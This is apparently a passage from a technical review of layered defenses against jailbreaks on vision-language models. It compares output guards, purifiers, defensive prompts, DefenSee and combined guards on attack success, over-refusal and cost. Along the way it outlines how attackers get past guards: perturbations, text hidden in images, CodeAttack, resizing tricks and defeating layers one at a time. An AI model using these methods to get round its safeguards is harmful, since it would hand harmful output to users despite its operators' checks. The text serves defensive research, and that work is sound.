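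Screening the model's answers is the best-supported defense against missed harm, because it cut the success of both prompt attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision by more than half. It isn't sufficient, though, since McKenzie and colleagues also got past an output guard. Checking the answer while the model writes it may help, because the guard then reads harmful content before any suffix meant to fool it. However, the user may receive part of a harmful answer before the guard stops it.

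Replacing input screening with output screening could also prevent false alarms if the guard read only the answer's text, because the guard would never receive the perturbed pixels. The service would then have to generate an answer to every request.

Screening the model's answers might also have stopped the attack on Qwen3-VL. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a separate safety classifier labelled the model's answer harmful, so screening answers with that classifier would by definition have blocked every attack they counted as successful. They didn't measure how many harmless answers it would also have blocked, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could ask the model to disguise its answer.

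## Combining several defenses

An operator can combine defenses by cleaning the image, adding a warning to the prompt and running a guard model, so that an attack that gets past one layer may fail at the next. BlueSuffix combines three steps in this way, and they worked better together than separately. But layers help only if they fail on different inputs, and people who recommend layering rarely test whether they do.

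### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three layers each miss 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attacks. If they all miss the same attacks, 20% still get through and two of the layers are useless. For any two layers,

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first missed})$$

Tests of two combined layers of defense should measure how often the second layer misses attacks that get past the first. For example, if each layer misses 20% of all attacks but the second misses 60% of those that get past the first, the pair misses 12%, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

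Combining layers can increase false alarms, because any one layer can stop a harmless request. Four layers that each wrongly stop 5% of harmless requests will together stop 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴) if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they all stop the same requests. Ideally, then, the layers would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless requests. Most services receive few attacks, so nearly everyone affected by the extra refusals would be an honest user.

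The 0.8% figure also applies only to a single attempt. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. An attacker can also defeat the layers one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues did this against a model with a text guard on either side, and got past all three on 71% of requests.

### Which layers help with which inputs

The table follows the three test inputs through four layers. It shows how a layer could stop the attack in inputs A and B, and how it could spoil the harmless request in input C.

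| Layer | A: perturbed photo, typed harmful question | B: harmful request written in the image | C: medicine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier | Removes a perturbation that wasn't made to survive it | No effect, since large text survives | May blur or change the dose |
| Caption step | Keeps the perturbation away from the final answer | Turns the request into text the model may refuse | May leave out the dose |
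| Defensive prompt | May help the model notice the typed question | Tells the model to look for harmful text | May cause a refusal of health questions |
| Multimodal guard | Can block the typed question, unless the perturbation fools it too | Can block the request if it reads and understands it | May flag medical advice or a patient's name |

All four layers can help against input A, but they aren't independent. The purifier and the caption step only prepare the request, and the model still has to refuse it. If the model's safety training is weak on some topic, both layers will fail on that topic.

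Three layers can help against input B, but all depend on a model understanding the words in the image, so an attacker who writes the request in code may defeat them all at once. On the medicine label, however, each layer can fail for a different reason, so the errors are likely to add up.

A layer built for one kind of attack may not help against another. In their study of encoded attacks, Zhang and colleagues tested CIDER on six kinds of readable image. It blocked up to 9% of the attack images but didn't stop any harmful request, because another attack in the set always succeeded on the same request. They later found errors in their version of CIDER and had not repeated the test, so a correct version might do better.

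### Defenses tested side by side

Before combining defenses, an operator needs to know how each one performs under the same conditions. *MMJ-Bench*, an early comparison from 2024, tested JailGuard, CIDER, AdaShield and a fine-tuning method on up to six models. No defense worked well on all of them. JailGuard cut the success rate of one perturbation attack from 51% to 18% on the smaller MiniGPT-4, but only from 57% to 45.5% on LLaVA-1.5. CIDER cut the success rate of another perturbation attack from 51% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 44% to 30.6% on the larger MiniGPT-4. AdaShield's fixed warning raised the success rate of HADES on Qwen-VL from 11% to 16%.

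The next table shows scores on the ordinary questions in MM-Vet, where higher is better.

| Model | No defense | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 28.5 | 19.1 | 15.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 26.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 49.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 26.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 29.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 22.7 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 20.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 19.7 | 4.9 | 16.1 | 24.7 |

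The two detectors lowered every score. *MMJ-Bench* describes AdaShield-A's effect as minimal or positive, which is true for most of the models, but LLaVA-1.5's score fell by half.

CIDER and AdaShield-A seem complementary, since CIDER targets perturbations and AdaShield-A targets readable attacks. *MMJ-Bench* tested each only on the attacks it was designed for and did not combine them. If the two defenses reduced LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score independently, using both would lower it to about 9.5, less than a third of the undefended model's score.

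### Several views of one image

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) combines several descriptions of the image in one defensive prompt. One program marks the regions that most and least affect an image model's output, another cuts out the foreground, and a third extracts any text. GPT-4o describes the first two results. The prompt contains these descriptions, the extracted text and the user's question, and tells the protected model to refuse if the request could lead to harm. To limit over-refusal, DefenSee skips these steps for inputs that resemble stored harmless examples and don't resemble stored attacks.

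The table shows average ASR on MM-SafetyBench and the share of MM-Vet's harmless questions that each system refused.

| Measure | ECSO | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-A | DefenSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, MiniGPT-4 | 43.04% | 10.34% | 8.11% | 1.40% |
| ASR, LLaVA | 35.10% | 0.50% | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| Over-refusal, MiniGPT-4 | 3.90% | 19.04% | 13.07% | 12.16% |
| Over-refusal, LLaVA | 3.21% | 30.28% | 28.21% | 13.76% |

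DefenSee had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but it refused about one in eight harmless questions. On LLaVA, AdaShield also stopped nearly every attack, so DefenSee's main advantage there was that it refused fewer harmless questions. Half of each ASR figure comes from keyword scoring, which favours defenses that tell the model which refusal phrase to use.

Wang and colleagues also removed one view at a time. On MiniGPT-4's hardest set of images, scored by keyword, all three views together let through 30 of 1,680 requests (1.79%), and any two let through 32 to 38 (1.90% to 2.26%), so the views mostly catch the same attacks. They also share a weakness, because the protected model makes the final decision however many descriptions it receives. The tests didn't include perturbation attacks.

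### Pairs that interact

Assuming that defenses act independently can also underestimate their combined effect. Long and colleagues tested pairs of defenses on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which refused 6% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench without any defense. Adding a safety reminder raised this to 12%, and replacing the image with a caption raised it to 16%. Using both raised it to 96%, compared with the roughly 21% expected if they had acted independently.

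The model became much more cautious overall and answered only 25% of harmless requests, down from 98%. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the same two defenses stopped 60% of harmful requests, and the model still answered 80% of harmless ones. Both defenses act on the same decision, so two small pushes toward refusal can have a large effect if together they are enough to make the model refuse. The study counted refusals by keyword, so some of the 96% may be answers with an added apology.

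Combining similar defenses helped less. On MOSSBench, the 7B model stopped 32% of the harmful requests with the reminder alone, but only 27% when a detailed safety policy was added. Operators therefore have to test the exact combination they plan to use, because results for the separate parts can overstate or understate how well it works.

### Combining two families of defense

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that different defenses can compensate for each other's failures. They measured best-of-suite attack success rate (ASR) over eleven attacks that encode requests as text or images. Their system asks the protected model to transcribe the image and restate the request in plain language, then gives the restatement to a guard model. A stricter version blocks the request if the guard model flags either the restatement or the unrewritten text.

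They combined this with the paraphrasing defense SemanticSmooth. The results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with WildGuard.

| System | Best-of-suite ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard alone | 77% | 48.2% |
| WildGuard reads the restatement | 68% | 62.3% |
| The same, with SemanticSmooth | 55% | 64% |
| WildGuard reads the restatement and the unrewritten text | 43% | 83.3% |
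| The same, with SemanticSmooth | 30% | 84.0% |

SemanticSmooth was useful alongside the guard, even though it left the best-of-suite attack success rate at 81% when used alone. It was strong against CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task and often got past the guard. It did little against text in images, but the guard could catch those attacks using the transcript, so few attacks could get past both defenses.

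The final attack success rate (ASR) of 30% was lower than in any of the 30 configurations that used only one family of defense, but it's unlikely to be a precise estimate. Without SemanticSmooth, the stricter system's ASR ranged from 35% to 56% over three runs. Zhang and colleagues tested the combination with only one guard and one model, and didn't correct their statistical tests for multiple comparisons. Adding SemanticSmooth prevented unsafe responses to 24 requests but led to unsafe responses to 11 that the system had previously handled safely, perhaps because some paraphrases were easier for the model to answer.

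SemanticSmooth added almost no over-refusal because the guard had already caused so much. Together they refused 84% of the benchmark's prompts, and the researchers say this makes the combination far from deployable. Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, since the benchmark consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, but the undefended model refused only 25.8% of the same prompts.

### What each layer costs

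The next table collects measured costs. A dash marks a gap in the measurements.

| Defense | Extra model calls | Time | Image detail lost | Access to the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | None | – | – | None |
| DiffPure | One diffusion run | 2.3 s per image | Text questions: 37.1% to 20.9% correct | None |
| DiffCAP | One shorter diffusion run | 1.1 s per image | Text questions: 37.1% to 28.3% correct | None |
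| CIDER | Denoiser and encoder | About 1 s | None if the image passes | None |
| JailGuard | Eight answers | 8 to 9 times as long | None if the image passes | Replies |
| Caption instead of image | One caption | 3.56 to 4.80 s | MM-Vet: 29.1 to 26.4 | Replies |
| ECSO | One, or three if it flags the draft | 5.15 to over 15 s | Only if it flags the draft | Replies |
| AdaShield-S | None | 5.15 to 5.23 s | None | Prompt |
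| AdaShield-A | CLIP search | 5.15 to 5.27 s | None | Prompt |
| DefenSee | GPT-4o and three smaller models | 5.15 to 6.68 s | – | Prompt |
| Nemotron 3.5 guard | One short verdict | 0.076 s | None | None |
| OutGuard | Small classifiers | 0.208 s | None | Internal states |
| Transcribe, restate and screen | 2.2 times as many calls as with a guard alone | 1.9 times as long | None | Replies |

Wang and colleagues timed ECSO, AdaShield and DefenSee on one machine, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The other times come from separate studies with different hardware, so small differences between them mean little. DefenSee may take longer than its average on requests that trigger its full process.

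Defensive prompts and small guard models add little computation, so they are practical to combine. Defenses that make the model answer repeatedly are much harder to combine, since SemanticSmooth alone adds about five model queries for every request that passes the guard. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among 11 defenses for text-only models, where methods that run several rounds added the most overhead and a simple statistical check on the prompt added almost none.

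### The order of the layers

A layer that changes the input can remove evidence that a later layer needs to detect an attack. In the study of encoded attacks, Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of CodeAttack's prompts when it read them directly, but only 21% after the model restated them in plain language. Adding the restatement step therefore raised the best-of-suite attack success rate (ASR) from 66% to 78%. When the guard also read the original prompts, ASR fell to 49%.

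Purifying an image before a guard model reads it may remove a perturbation meant to fool the guard, but it may also blur small harmful text. Purification would remove the noise that CIDER detects, so CIDER should run on the original image.

The greater danger is that the guard and the model receive different images. If the guard checks a purified copy but the model receives the original, the guard can't detect the perturbation or any small text that purification erased. If the guard checks the original but the model receives a resized copy, an attacker could try to design an image whose harmful text becomes readable only after resizing. The guard should at least check the exact image the model receives.

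Letting the guard model check the original text as well as the restatement gives it more chances to catch an attack, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid false alarms by blocking a request only if the guard flagged both versions. With WildGuard, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 76%, compared with 61% when WildGuard read only the restatement, and over-refusal was still 57%.

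Their system also has the guard read a transcript of the image while the model responds to the original. They tested an automated attacker that could choose how to present each request, and it mostly chose faint text that is hard to transcribe. This gave it no measurable advantage over typed text, because the same model transcribed the text and answered the request, and text too faint for one task was too faint for the other. An operator who uses a cheaper model for transcription would lose this protection whenever the main model can read text that the cheaper one can't.
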